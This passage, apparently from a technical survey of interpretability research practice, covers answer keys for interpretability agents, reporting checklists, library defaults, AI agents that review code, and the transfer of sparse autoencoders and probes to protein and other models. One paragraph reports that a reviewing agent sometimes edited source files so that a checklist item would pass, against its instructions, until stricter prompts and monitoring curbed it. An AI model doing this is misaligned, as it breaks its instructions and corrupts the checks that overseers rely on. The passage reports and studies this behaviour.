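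They recommend testing each tool on models from several training methods, including student models, and reporting how often each model shows the habit. Their models are small and the habits are benign, so the percentages may not hold for deception in a large model. Most of the better results also required access to the model as it was before it learned the habit, which an auditor may not have.

### Published findings as an answer key

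Researchers sometimes take the known answer from the literature instead of building it into a model. They have started to test AI agents that do interpretability research this way, checking whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as a published study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. Given the components of a circuit, the agent ran experiments to work out what each one did. For six circuits, another language model compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

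The agent looked competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system that got one fixed batch of results and couldn't run its own experiments. The score was based only on the final answer, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One study had described an attention head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the study would lose marks even though its answer might be correct.

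The agent may also already know the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the John and Mary sentences, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment. It hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terminology. It also got some heads wrong, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

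To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{scrambled result}.$$

An agent that worked purely from memory would be equally accurate at any $\alpha$. Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ went above 0.7, so the agent did use the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

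Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to score groupings of attention heads without a published answer. A good grouping puts interchangeable heads together, so swapping the weights of two heads in the same group should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published ones scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The score can detect a bad grouping but not a wrong description of what a group does.

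A newly compiled Tracr model would be a better test of descriptions, because no paper has described its circuit. The agent might still guess how a model sorts a list, since there are few sensible ways to do it. The researcher could make guessing harder by compiling programs that do something arbitrary, such as counting the x's that come after the second comma.

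## Checklists, reporting standards and software defaults

Randomization tests, benchmarks and ground-truth models only help researchers who know to use them. A checklist can introduce a test to someone who has never read the paper behind it, such as a reviewer from another field, but only if it names the test or at least describes the problem well enough for the reader to think of the test.

For example, a team might apply a saliency method to a new kind of model and publish the maps without running the method on a copy of the model with random weights. Nobody would then know whether the maps would have looked the same on that copy. Only some of the existing checklists, reporting standards and software defaults would expose this omission.

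### Fact sheets and method cards

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes that every explanation method come with a standard description. The template has 36 items in five groups. Nine items cover what the method works on and how much computing it takes, ten cover how people use it, and eleven cover qualities of the explanation, such as truthfulness and brevity. Four cover safety, including whether explanations leak private data, and two cover how researchers validated the method.

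They filled in a sheet for LIME, a popular method that varies an input slightly, records the model's predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. They warn that LIME's random sampling can make its explanations unstable, and suggest fixing the random seed. They also state that nobody has studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, although their paper cites studies that found instability. Consistency and stability are separate properties in the template, so both statements may be true. But a user who read only the sheet would not learn that researchers had already found LIME's explanations to be unstable.

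None of the 36 items requires a run on a random model, and the reference list omits the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Four items come close:

- *Caveats and assumptions* is a free-text field, so it can hold the warning only if the person who fills it in already knows about it.
- *Soundness* compares the explanation's predictions with the model's. This suits LIME, which builds a small predictive model, but a saliency map makes no predictions.
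- *Synthetic experiments* leaves the choice of experiment to the authors.
- *Explanation invariance* includes the expectation that explanations of the same input will be comparable across different models trained on the same data. A method that ignores the weights would do very well on this.

The sheets are voluntary, and users can complete as much of each one as they like. Sokol and Flach also want the sheets to be online and versioned so that other people can add to them later. Someone who discovers a new failure could then add it to the method's sheet as a caveat, even though the original paper stays the same.

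*Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022) proposes method cards. A model card describes one trained model, while a method card gives guidance on how to use a machine-learning method properly. The proposed cards cover methods for building models, but the format would also suit interpretability methods. A card for Guided Backpropagation could include an instruction to compare its maps with those from a copy of the model with random weights before using them for debugging. The paper also suggests that the cards could be used in static analyzers, which are programs that inspect code without running it. Such an analyzer could detect that a script uses Guided Backpropagation and show the instruction to a user who had never looked for a card.

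### Checklists for medical AI

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI) presents a checklist for authors and reviewers of papers on clinical decision support. Its 14 items fall under purpose, clinical attributes, decision attributes and model attributes, and it specifies where in the paper to report each one. The recommendations may vary with the system, so two teams could both complete the checklist after running quite different tests.

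*Evaluating Explainability*, which comes from the US Food and Drug Administration but does not represent its policy, proposes four criteria for explanations of medical AI, to be applied in order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A method that ignores the model's weights could be perfectly consistent, and its maps might look plausible, but it should fail on fidelity. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* describes an earlier set of clinical guidelines, which it attributes to Jin and colleagues, that includes truthfulness, a criterion similar to fidelity.

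Both words name the right property, but the result depends on how a team measures it. A team unaware of randomization tests might remove the highlighted pixels, see the class score fall, and conclude that its maps were faithful. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient methods on a test of this type but did badly when they randomized the weights.

### A reporting pipeline

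*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a more demanding procedure. Authors first specify the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts ($\mu$), the kinds of explanation they will consider ($\mathcal{E}$), and how they will score a wrong answer ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

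where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts.

In an invented example, a team proposes a circuit and uses it to predict the model's output in 200 tests, each of which replaces an attention head's activations with those from another prompt. The circuit predicts 170 outputs correctly, so its error, the fraction of wrong predictions, is 0.15. The team reports this figure because a large error for even the best circuit would mean that no circuit of this kind fits well. If a second, incompatible circuit has the same error, the team reports both instead of choosing one.

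The team then estimates the uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis with other seeds and prompts, and compares the score with computational nulls such as randomized networks. Finally, it states whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. Authors don't have to write out the formula, but they should be able to state their three choices.

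A team that followed this procedure in good faith would probably discover that its saliency method ignores the weights. But the team chooses the null, and it could choose one that can't fail. For example, a team with a linear probe could randomly rotate the activations, which the probe can undo, and still meet the requirement. The paper acknowledges a similar freedom in the first step, where teams can pick questions that favour their explanation as long as they report the choice.

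It also exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The exemption is sensible, but a team could call a striking heatmap exploratory in its methods section and then cite it as evidence in the paper's abstract.

### Pitfall tables and a worked audit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists four general pitfalls: explanations that fail on broader data, cherry-picked examples, missing sanity checks and a lack of causal validation. For missing sanity checks, it tells auditors to run the method on null baselines and verify that the results get worse. The saliency team's work lacked this check.

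A second table lists pitfalls by method but omits random models. Its entry on probing recommends causal interventions, and its entry on sparse autoencoders recommends interventions and checking whether a latent fails to activate when it should. A researcher who read only the entry for their own method would miss the null baseline, although an appendix table recommends random models for checking automated descriptions of latents. The ten-step audit for activation patching also omits random models. Its baselines are runs of the trained model on normal and altered prompts.

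Lan and colleagues illustrate auditing with an imaginary study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. The study passes seven steps of the audit but fails on its metric. Its researchers had measured how much patching a component raised the probability of "urgent". When the auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components the study identified as important have almost no effect.

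An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Before patching, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 30%, "non-urgent" 15% and all other words 55%. After patching, these become 50%, 25% and 25%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by 20 points, but only because the model is less likely to say something else. "Urgent" is still twice as likely as "non-urgent", so the logit difference is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ both times. An auditor would gain very little by applying this rule to an ordinary two-class classifier, because the probability there depends only on the logit difference.

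The instruments differ a lot in how they would handle the missing run on a random model:

| Instrument | Closest item | Would it expose the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability fact sheet | Caveats and assumptions | Only if the writer already knows the caveat |
| Method card | Guidance on proper use | Only if the card's writer includes the test |
| Four criteria for medical AI | Fidelity | Only if the measure depends on the weights |
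| Reporting pipeline | Comparison with computational nulls | Yes, if the authors choose a suitable null |
| General pitfall table | Missing sanity checks | Yes |
| Ten-step audit for activation patching | Normal and altered prompts as baselines | No |

### Two accounts of the same network

Lan and colleagues motivate their proposal with a dispute about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must predict the result of doing one after the other.

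In a peer-reviewed 2023 paper, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks trained to multiply elements of a group represent the elements as matrices and multiply those. Stander and colleagues studied the same model and task in a peer-reviewed 2024 paper and argued for a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group called cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure missing from both earlier accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). The matrices in the first account shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. For rearrangements of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues used this structure to build a more complete explanation, which they describe as a step towards unifying the two earlier ones.

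They also tested the explanation strictly by turning it into a program that takes a network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A wrong explanation can't inflate the guarantee, because the program checks how far the real network departs from the idealized one. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

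The program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the program's estimates may be too cautious.

Lan and colleagues blame the original conflict on inconsistent methods, while Wu and colleagues blame incomplete explanations and a lack of rigorous evaluation. A checklist can make methods more consistent, but it can't reveal structure that nobody has noticed. Comparing against a random network probably wouldn't have settled the dispute either, since both accounts described patterns that training had produced. Researchers made progress by using a demanding test that graded how well each explanation held up.

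### Continuous reviewing and claim tracking

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a website where researchers post replications, negative results, partial results and small corrections, which are now scattered across forums and private messages. Users would also draft guidelines there, debate them with links to experiments, and revise them as evidence comes in.

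The site would track what each claim depends on, down to a particular experiment or plot. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would lower the rating of every claim that relied on it and alert the people who follow those claims. Lan and colleagues suggest calculating the ratings with probabilistic soft logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, but they leave the final judgement to people.

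This could help with a weakness of ordinary papers, which is that readers aren't alerted when later work undermines an assumption the paper depends on. For example, a study that debugs a classifier with Guided Backpropagation depends on the assumption that the maps respond to the weights. With claim tracking, its readers would have received an alert when Adebayo and colleagues published their results.

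But most caveats hold only under certain conditions. The same alert would be wrong for a study of the object detector EfficientDet-D0, because Guided Backpropagation is identical to the plain gradient in that model. The system would need to store the condition along with the claim. Someone would also have to enter these dependencies, and a radiologist who never visits the site would see no alerts. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs active users, which it doesn't have yet.

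They also warn that passing a checklist can give people "a false sense of rigor". They want any standard to be one consideration among many, and think nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. For their own demonstration, they built a tool in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and marks ten guidelines as met or unmet. A toy explanation of the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary met eight, including the one on null baselines. But the tool checks only whether the text gives evidence of a test, so an author could get the same mark by describing a test that never took place.

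### Whether checklists change what researchers do

Neither Sokol and Flach nor Lan and colleagues tested whether researchers who use their instruments make fewer mistakes. Sokol and Flach argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems, but they wrote the LIME sheet after those problems were known. Lan and colleagues cite standards in biology, medicine and software engineering as precedents but give no figures on how well people follow them.

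Sokol and Flach also point to fields outside AI where checklists have helped skilled people avoid simple but dangerous mistakes. Their example is a list that accounts for every tool after surgery, but they give no figures either.

An item such as "state whether you ran the method on a randomized model, and give the result" might catch a simple omission, as a count of surgical tools does. It's less clear that the item would improve the research itself, because the right null depends on the claim, whereas a tool count works much the same way after every operation. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* lists several reporting standards for medical AI, including CONSORT-AI for reports of clinical trials, but cautions that a completed checklist can't substitute for external validation or evidence of clinical utility.

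### What the software runs by default

A software default reaches even people who have never heard of a caveat, because it applies unless they change it. At present, most defaults leave out sanity checks. Captum, a library of attribution methods, takes a model and an input and returns a score for each part of the input, but it doesn't create a randomized copy of the model for comparison. Quantus offers the weight test, including the two revised versions by Hedström and colleagues, but the user has to select it. SAELens, a toolkit for sparse autoencoders, trains on the model that the user names, so anyone who wants a baseline on a random model has to set up a second training run.

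Computing time explains some of this. On many models, a saliency library could randomize the weights five times and recompute a map within seconds, so it could reasonably show the comparison next to every heatmap. A single random baseline for a sparse autoencoder would double the training time, but a toolkit could still print a reminder that no baseline exists.

A bad default could mislead users, though. If a library ran the original weight test and reported only how similar the maps were, random noise would pass, and users might never ask what the pass meant. Users can also lose a default test when they change models, as they do with SAEBench's RAVEL test outside Gemma 2 2B.

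Benchmarks fall between written rules and library defaults. MIB includes random circuits among its comparisons, so researchers who submit a new search method can compare it with chance without setting up the control themselves.

### Reviewers that run the code

Most checklists rely on what authors write about their work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent, based on Claude Code, that also runs a study's code. The agent works through a yes-or-no checklist covering whether the conclusions match the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold on a new model or new data.

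Bai and colleagues tested the agent on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating published studies and half answering open questions, and the other ten were code repositories from human researchers. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on the match between claims and evidence. The most common inconsistency was missing information on statistical significance, which, they note, leading machine-learning conferences already ask about. However, most of these projects were not written for a conference, so this is weak evidence about whether the conferences' checklists work.

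Some of these failures would have been hard to spot in a report. In a replication of a study on acronyms, the original agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while the reviewing agent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another project, the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

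Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project. The agent agreed with them on more than 80% of the items. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found and 51 they had missed. The human reviews took 2.2 hours on average. The agent typically took less than half an hour for a project by an AI agent and about an hour for a human-written repository.

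The 51 extra failures should be discounted somewhat. The agent reviewed each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run, while the humans had one attempt. The authors rated the agent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5 for quality, but they rated only one run. Many of the disagreements on reproducibility were about repeated blocks of code, which make a project untidy but don't make its conclusions wrong.

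When Bai and colleagues prevented the agent from running code, or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45%, slightly below the 50% or so expected from a coin toss. The restricted versions marked too many items as failed, probably in part because they couldn't confirm something like "the code runs without error" by reading. The drop is therefore a good reason to distrust a purely text-based audit of whether the tests worked, but it doesn't mean that reading is worthless for judging an argument.

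In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to make an item pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated the problem, and Bai and colleagues also restricted the agent's access to files and monitored changes.

The report from a project on unanswerable questions claimed that a particular circuit was important, but disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The project included this suitable control and recorded the result, but the claim was not changed. An agent carrying out an execution-based review identified the contradiction, while the human reviewer noted only that the justification was insufficient.

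Yet the checklist has no item that requires a run on a random model. The closest item is about whether an effect is large compared with baseline behaviour or ordinary variation, and a team could satisfy it without randomizing any weights. The item on generalization might favour a faulty method, because a team can satisfy it by confirming the finding on one example from a new model. A saliency method that outlines the bird regardless of the weights will draw the same outline on every new model, so the finding will appear to generalize.

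## Moving a method to a new architecture: the steps and a worked case

Sensible-looking output doesn't show that a method has survived a move to a new architecture, so whoever moves it has to decide in advance what result would count against it. Seven steps cover most of what can go wrong:

| Step | What goes wrong without it | How the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the original result assumed about the architecture and the data | The method reads or changes the wrong thing | Often it doesn't, because the code still runs and returns numbers |
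| 2. Search for critiques by the method's name, outside one's own field | The team repeats a known mistake | A reader from the other field points it out after publication |
| 3. Choose a null that keeps the simple statistics of the input | The team credits training with patterns that were already in the input | A randomized model scores about as well |
| 4. Add a case with a planted answer | The team can't tell a faulty method from an unusual model | Two methods disagree and nothing settles it |
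| 5. Repeat over seeds | Accidents of one run become findings | A second run returns different latents |
| 6. Compare the difference with the noise | A ranking reflects chance | The order changes on a rerun |
| 7. Word the claim to match | Readers rely on something nobody tested | The finding fails when someone uses it as a tool |

The order of the steps matters because a team can't choose a fair null until it knows which simple patterns the new data contain. Sparse autoencoders for proteins are a good worked case because the first team to publish on them ran one of the key controls and some later teams didn't.

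### What changes when the text is a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns by predicting hidden ones. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons, and each layer's autoencoder had 10,240 latents.

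Two assumptions from language models fail here. The first is that the vocabulary is large. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, but there are so few kinds of amino acid that this autoencoder has about 500 latents for each, and it could use hundreds of them just to encode which amino acid is present. The second is that a person can read ten examples and guess what they have in common, which hardly anyone can do when the examples are protein sequences instead of sentences.

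Simon and Zou replaced the human reader with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark features of proteins such as binding sites. They tested the latents against 433 of these features and counted an F1 above 0.5 as a match. They had to adapt the score because the experts often mark whole regions. One latent was active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside these domains, but its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised this latent's recall to 1.

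This repair is reasonable, but it makes high recall easy to get. A latent that is active on every glycine, a common amino acid, will hit nearly every long region. Only its low precision stops it from counting as a match.

### Warnings from outside biology

Heap and colleagues published their warning about random transformers after *InterPLM* came out, but a search today for "sparse autoencoder" and "random" would find it. *InterPLM*, by Simon and Zou, cites a similar, earlier observation about language models.

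The LessWrong post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens*, which a search of biology journals would miss, warns that a supposed feature in a protein model may reflect the structure of the input instead of the workings of the model. Its example is a hypothetical model that gives every segment of six amino acids a random vector. Such a model has learned nothing, but a segment that recurs throughout a protein family would get the same vector each time. An autoencoder could then give that segment a latent, and the latent would look like a detector for the family.

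### The randomized control and its limits

Simon and Zou built a null model by shuffling the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and bias vectors, then trained autoencoders on it. Shuffling preserves the scale of the weights and still gives each amino acid a consistent starting vector. None of the shuffled model's latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with up to 2,548 per layer for the real model, but hundreds each tracked a single kind of amino acid.

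The comparison slightly favoured the real model. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer on the real model but tried only six settings per layer on the shuffled one, and each time kept the autoencoder that matched Swiss-Prot best. The extra attempts can't explain a gap this large, so the control is good evidence that, in this model, the matches depend on trained weights.

It is less clear whether the result extends to larger models. Simon and Zou tested only the smallest ESM-2, and in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, random language models lagged behind trained ones at the smallest sizes but not at the largest. A review on the preprint review site PREreview credits the randomized comparison as part of the paper's validation and asks why Simon and Zou didn't use larger versions of ESM-2.

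The shuffled network may also scramble short segments that the imaginary model in the LessWrong post would preserve. If so, the control rules out latents that track one amino acid but not latents that recognize a memorized stretch of six amino acids.

The control also covers only the Swiss-Prot matches, which label fewer than 20% of the latents. For a wider sample, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write descriptions of latents and use them to predict how active each latent would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72, but they don't report this figure for the shuffled model. The control may matter more for this score, because "active on cysteine" could accurately describe a latent from a random network.

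Another option is to shuffle the protein sequences instead of scrambling the model. *Computational mapping of resistance-relevant signals in proteins* tests its classifiers this way, shuffling single amino acids, then adjacent pairs, then blocks of three. Shuffling single amino acids preserves how often each occurs, and shuffling blocks of three also preserves many short segments. If a latent responds just as strongly after blocks of three are shuffled, it probably doesn't depend on any longer pattern. The procedure moves at least 10% of the positions at once, so anyone who reuses it should check that the shuffling reaches the positions where the latent was active.

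### An illustrative count

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains an autoencoder with 1,000 latents on a protein model and calls a latent "biological" if its F1 with any annotation is above 0.5. One of the annotations is the disulfide bond, which joins two cysteines. Suppose that 40% of the cysteines in the data are part of such a bond. A latent that is active on every cysteine has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

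$$\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 + 1} \approx 0.57.$$

The team counts it as a disulfide-bond detector. With a recall of 1, any precision above one third is enough to pass.

The team then repeats the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights:

| What the latent tracks | Trained model | Randomized model |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of amino acid | 280 | 290 |
| A longer pattern | 120 | 10 |
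| Total called biological | 400 | 300 |

Without the control, the team would have reported 400 biological latents. The randomized model has three quarters as many, and nearly all of them track a single amino acid. Training seems to have added only about 110 latents, all of which track longer patterns.

A badly chosen null would have hidden this. If the team had fed the trained model fresh noise for every token, cysteine would have had no consistent vector, the null count would have dropped close to zero, and all 400 latents would have seemed to pass. A simple safeguard is to score the 20 amino acids against every annotation and count a latent only if it clearly beats the best of them. Simon and Zou's count for the shuffled model was zero instead of 300, so their concepts and threshold evidently kept such latents out.

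### Planted answers, seeds and noise

Swiss-Prot records what experts know about proteins, which may differ from what ESM-2 computes. To test the method against a known answer, a team could train a small model on artificial sequences that follow a rule, such as a glycine at every third position, and check whether the autoencoder finds the rule.

Simon and Zou came closest to this with a natural pattern of the same kind. Glycine recurs at every third position in collagen-like proteins, and three of their latents are active there. When they increased one of these latents at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Changing latents that track glycine in general affected only the position where the change was made, so the effect doesn't come just from adding more "glycine" to the activations. Simon and Zou tested only a few simple sequences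 and say that more work is needed.

The findings should also hold across several seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same language models. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a match across seeds with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, although population-level statistics were stable. If protein autoencoders behave similarly, a biologist can report roughly how many latents match binding sites, but shouldn't expect to find latent 9047 again after retraining. Simon and Zou's 20 autoencoders per layer can't show whether they do, because their settings differ and the analysis used only the best one.

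Repeated runs also show how large a difference noise alone can produce. Suppose the invented team retrains its autoencoder five times and finds 120, 112, 127, 118 and 123 latents for longer patterns. The standard deviation is about 5.6. By the formula Chanin used for benchmark scores, two single runs would have to differ by about 22 before the team could conclude that one layer has more of these latents than another. The PREreview notes that layer 5 of ESM-2 seemed to have more matching latents than layer 4, which *InterPLM* examines most closely, but nobody can tell whether that difference is real without repeated runs.

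Comparing examples by eye makes it harder to tell a real difference from noise. Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activated rare latents in trained and random autoencoders for CLIP, a model that links images and text. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 looked clearer, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Wording the claim

In Simon and Zou's control, latents matching these Swiss-Prot concepts appeared only when the 8-million-parameter model had its trained weights. This supports a narrower claim than their suggestion that meaningful features require learned weights. They are more careful when a latent is active on a protein that lacks the expected annotation. In one such case, they looked the protein up in another database, which confirmed that the annotation was missing. For possible new binding sites, they say further work is needed.

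A latent can match a concept on average without detecting it reliably. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA language model, had reported a latent associated with prophages, which are viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the latent on its own genomes. In some genomes the latent was cleanly active on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was fair to describe the latent as associated with prophages, but the claim that it detects them would have needed this test.

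*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), another study of autoencoders on ESM-2, sets a good example for describing latents with no known function. When such latents help predict a protein property, the paper only hypothesizes that they play a role in an unknown mechanism.

### What later biology papers compared with

In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Boltz-2 keeps a vector for each token and each pair of tokens, so a complex of 1,000 tokens has a million pair vectors. They argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders "do not transfer cleanly" to this design. In their version, they compress the pair vectors into a short summary for each token, then train one set of latents to reconstruct both kinds of vector.

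They adopted Simon and Zou's scoring, including the generous recall, but their main results compare their latents with ordinary neurons from a larger ESM-2 and don't include a randomized model. Latents from one layer matched 29.1% of the concepts at the level of single tokens, and the neurons matched 0.8%. Both the model and the use of an autoencoder differ, so we can't tell which one caused the gap. Comparing the latents with neurons from Boltz-2 would isolate the effect of the autoencoder, and comparing them with latents from a randomized Boltz-2 would show what training contributed.

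Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used the latents of a protein model with 6 billion parameters to predict the type of reaction an enzyme carries out. Their predictions were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a classifier that saw only which three-letter segments occur in the protein. That baseline keeps simple input statistics, so it is a partial version of the third step. The comparison shows that the latents carry more information than short segments do, but not that the latents' descriptions, which GPT-5 wrote, are correct. The results also don't include a randomized model, and this omission matters more at this size if protein models follow the pattern Heap and colleagues found in text models.

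The paper presents the latents that distinguish enzyme classes as mechanistically interpretable. The most informative latent for hydrolases has a description that fits their chemistry well, but its mutual information with the class is only 0.025. That removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in the benchmark is a hydrolase, so the prediction must depend mostly on other latents.

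The risk of mistaking input statistics for biology is greatest with RNA, which has only four common bases. Kim and Nam (2026), in *SAE-RNA*, had GPT-5 label the latents of an RNA model. All 15 labels in their two sample tables name a run of one base or a region rich in one or two, such as "Poly-G" or "U-rich". The prompt gave GPT-5 the base composition, which probably encouraged such labels. Most of the labels also add a structural context, such as "stem" for a latent with about half of its activity in stems, but that context means little unless we know how much of the RNA consists of stems. A random network would preserve which base is present, so its latents might well get similar labels, but the main results don't include that comparison. Kim and Nam call the work exploratory and say it is hard to tell a meaningful motif from a correlated sequence feature or noise.

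*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the method by using biological annotations during training to tie certain latents to chosen concepts. Those latents then work much like probes, so a match with the annotations is partly a result of the training. This calls for different controls, and suitable ones would be the same autoencoder trained with shuffled annotations and another trained on a randomized protein model.

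### Attribution on single-cell models

Single-cell models take as input how active each gene is in one cell. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied the saliency method LRP to predictions of cell type and checked whether the highest-scoring genes were known markers of that type.

In photographs, some saliency maps pick up the brightness of the pixels. Here, a score could similarly follow a gene's expression and still seem to work, because many markers are strongly expressed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore also ranked the genes by expression alone. LRP recovered the markers far better than this ranking did, so expression can't account for its success.

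The LRP results were harder to interpret for Cell2Sentence, a family of models that represents a cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most strongly expressed. LRP gave most of the relevance to genes near the start, either because those genes are informative or because the model is biased towards early positions. Shuffling the list wouldn't show which, because the order also encodes the expression levels. Putting neutral text before the list would move every gene without changing the order, but the model may handle such unfamiliar input poorly.

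Scoring each gene separately can also hide the effects of gene combinations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined four pairs of similar blood cell types, where the two types in each pair share marker genes. The shared markers had almost no relevance by themselves and became relevant mainly through interactions with the cell's other genes. Someone who tested each marker in isolation could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them.

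To plant a known answer, they simulated cells with 128 genes and specified which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter alters one gene, then compared the LRP scores with the true network. They used two nulls, one with entirely random weights and one that kept the pretrained part of the model but left the final part untrained. Comparing the two nulls shows what pretraining contributes.

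They ran five copies of each null, which is enough to see the spread but too few for the significance test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. With five random models, the smallest possible p-value in that test is 1/6, or about 0.17.

As with cues planted in images, the model may not have learned a given regulatory link, so LRP isn't necessarily wrong when it misses one. Across all genes, the trained model's error was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from predicting the average response. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the findings depend strongly on the choice of biological reference, baseline and null model.

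### Probes on recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. State-space models such as Mamba are newer and work in a similar way. In 2024 Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested interpretability tools made for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent model, and found that most of them worked. That was a useful first result, but a tool that works on a new architecture can still have all the faults it had on transformers.

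*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) investigates one such fault in transformers, Mamba and older recurrent networks. It affects the test of removing a probe's direction and measuring the damage, which was suggested for the hypothetical speech team. As an added check, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations.

The new probe recovered the information almost every time. Jiang tested 15 combinations of task and architecture with four seeds each. After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. On the parity task, where the model tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, the probe's accuracy on one layer of Mamba was 0.987 before the removal, and a new probe scored 0.988 afterwards.

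To see why, suppose the activations store the same fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. If the model uses the second copy, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends entirely on $y$. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses, which shows that it reads that copy but not that it couldn't use the second instead.

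To fix this, Jiang keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of them in the running model. Removing many directions does damage in itself, so Jiang compares the result with deleting random sets of the same size. In two pretrained models, this erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random sets lowered it by less than 0.03. Some of these representations had looked unused in the single-direction test. The random sets may contain less of the activations' variance than the erased ones, so a stricter control would also match variance, as Jiang does for single directions. The method also can't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

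Other problems were specific to the architecture. A Mamba block returns its new output and the running total from earlier blocks separately, and a researcher has to add them to get the activations after that block. Someone who saves only the running total gets the activations from one block earlier. The relative difference between the two sets of activations was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. With this mistake, a probe would read one set while the intervention changed the other, and no error message would appear.

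Jiang's results also show the risk of describing an architecture from a single task. On parity, Mamba's early layers were hard to read and its last layer was nearly perfect, while the transformer built up the answer gradually. On a task about the depth of nested brackets, the transformer was at its ceiling from the first layer, while Mamba built up gradually. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus closing ones, so early success on that task may reflect simple counting.

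### Which checks survived the moves

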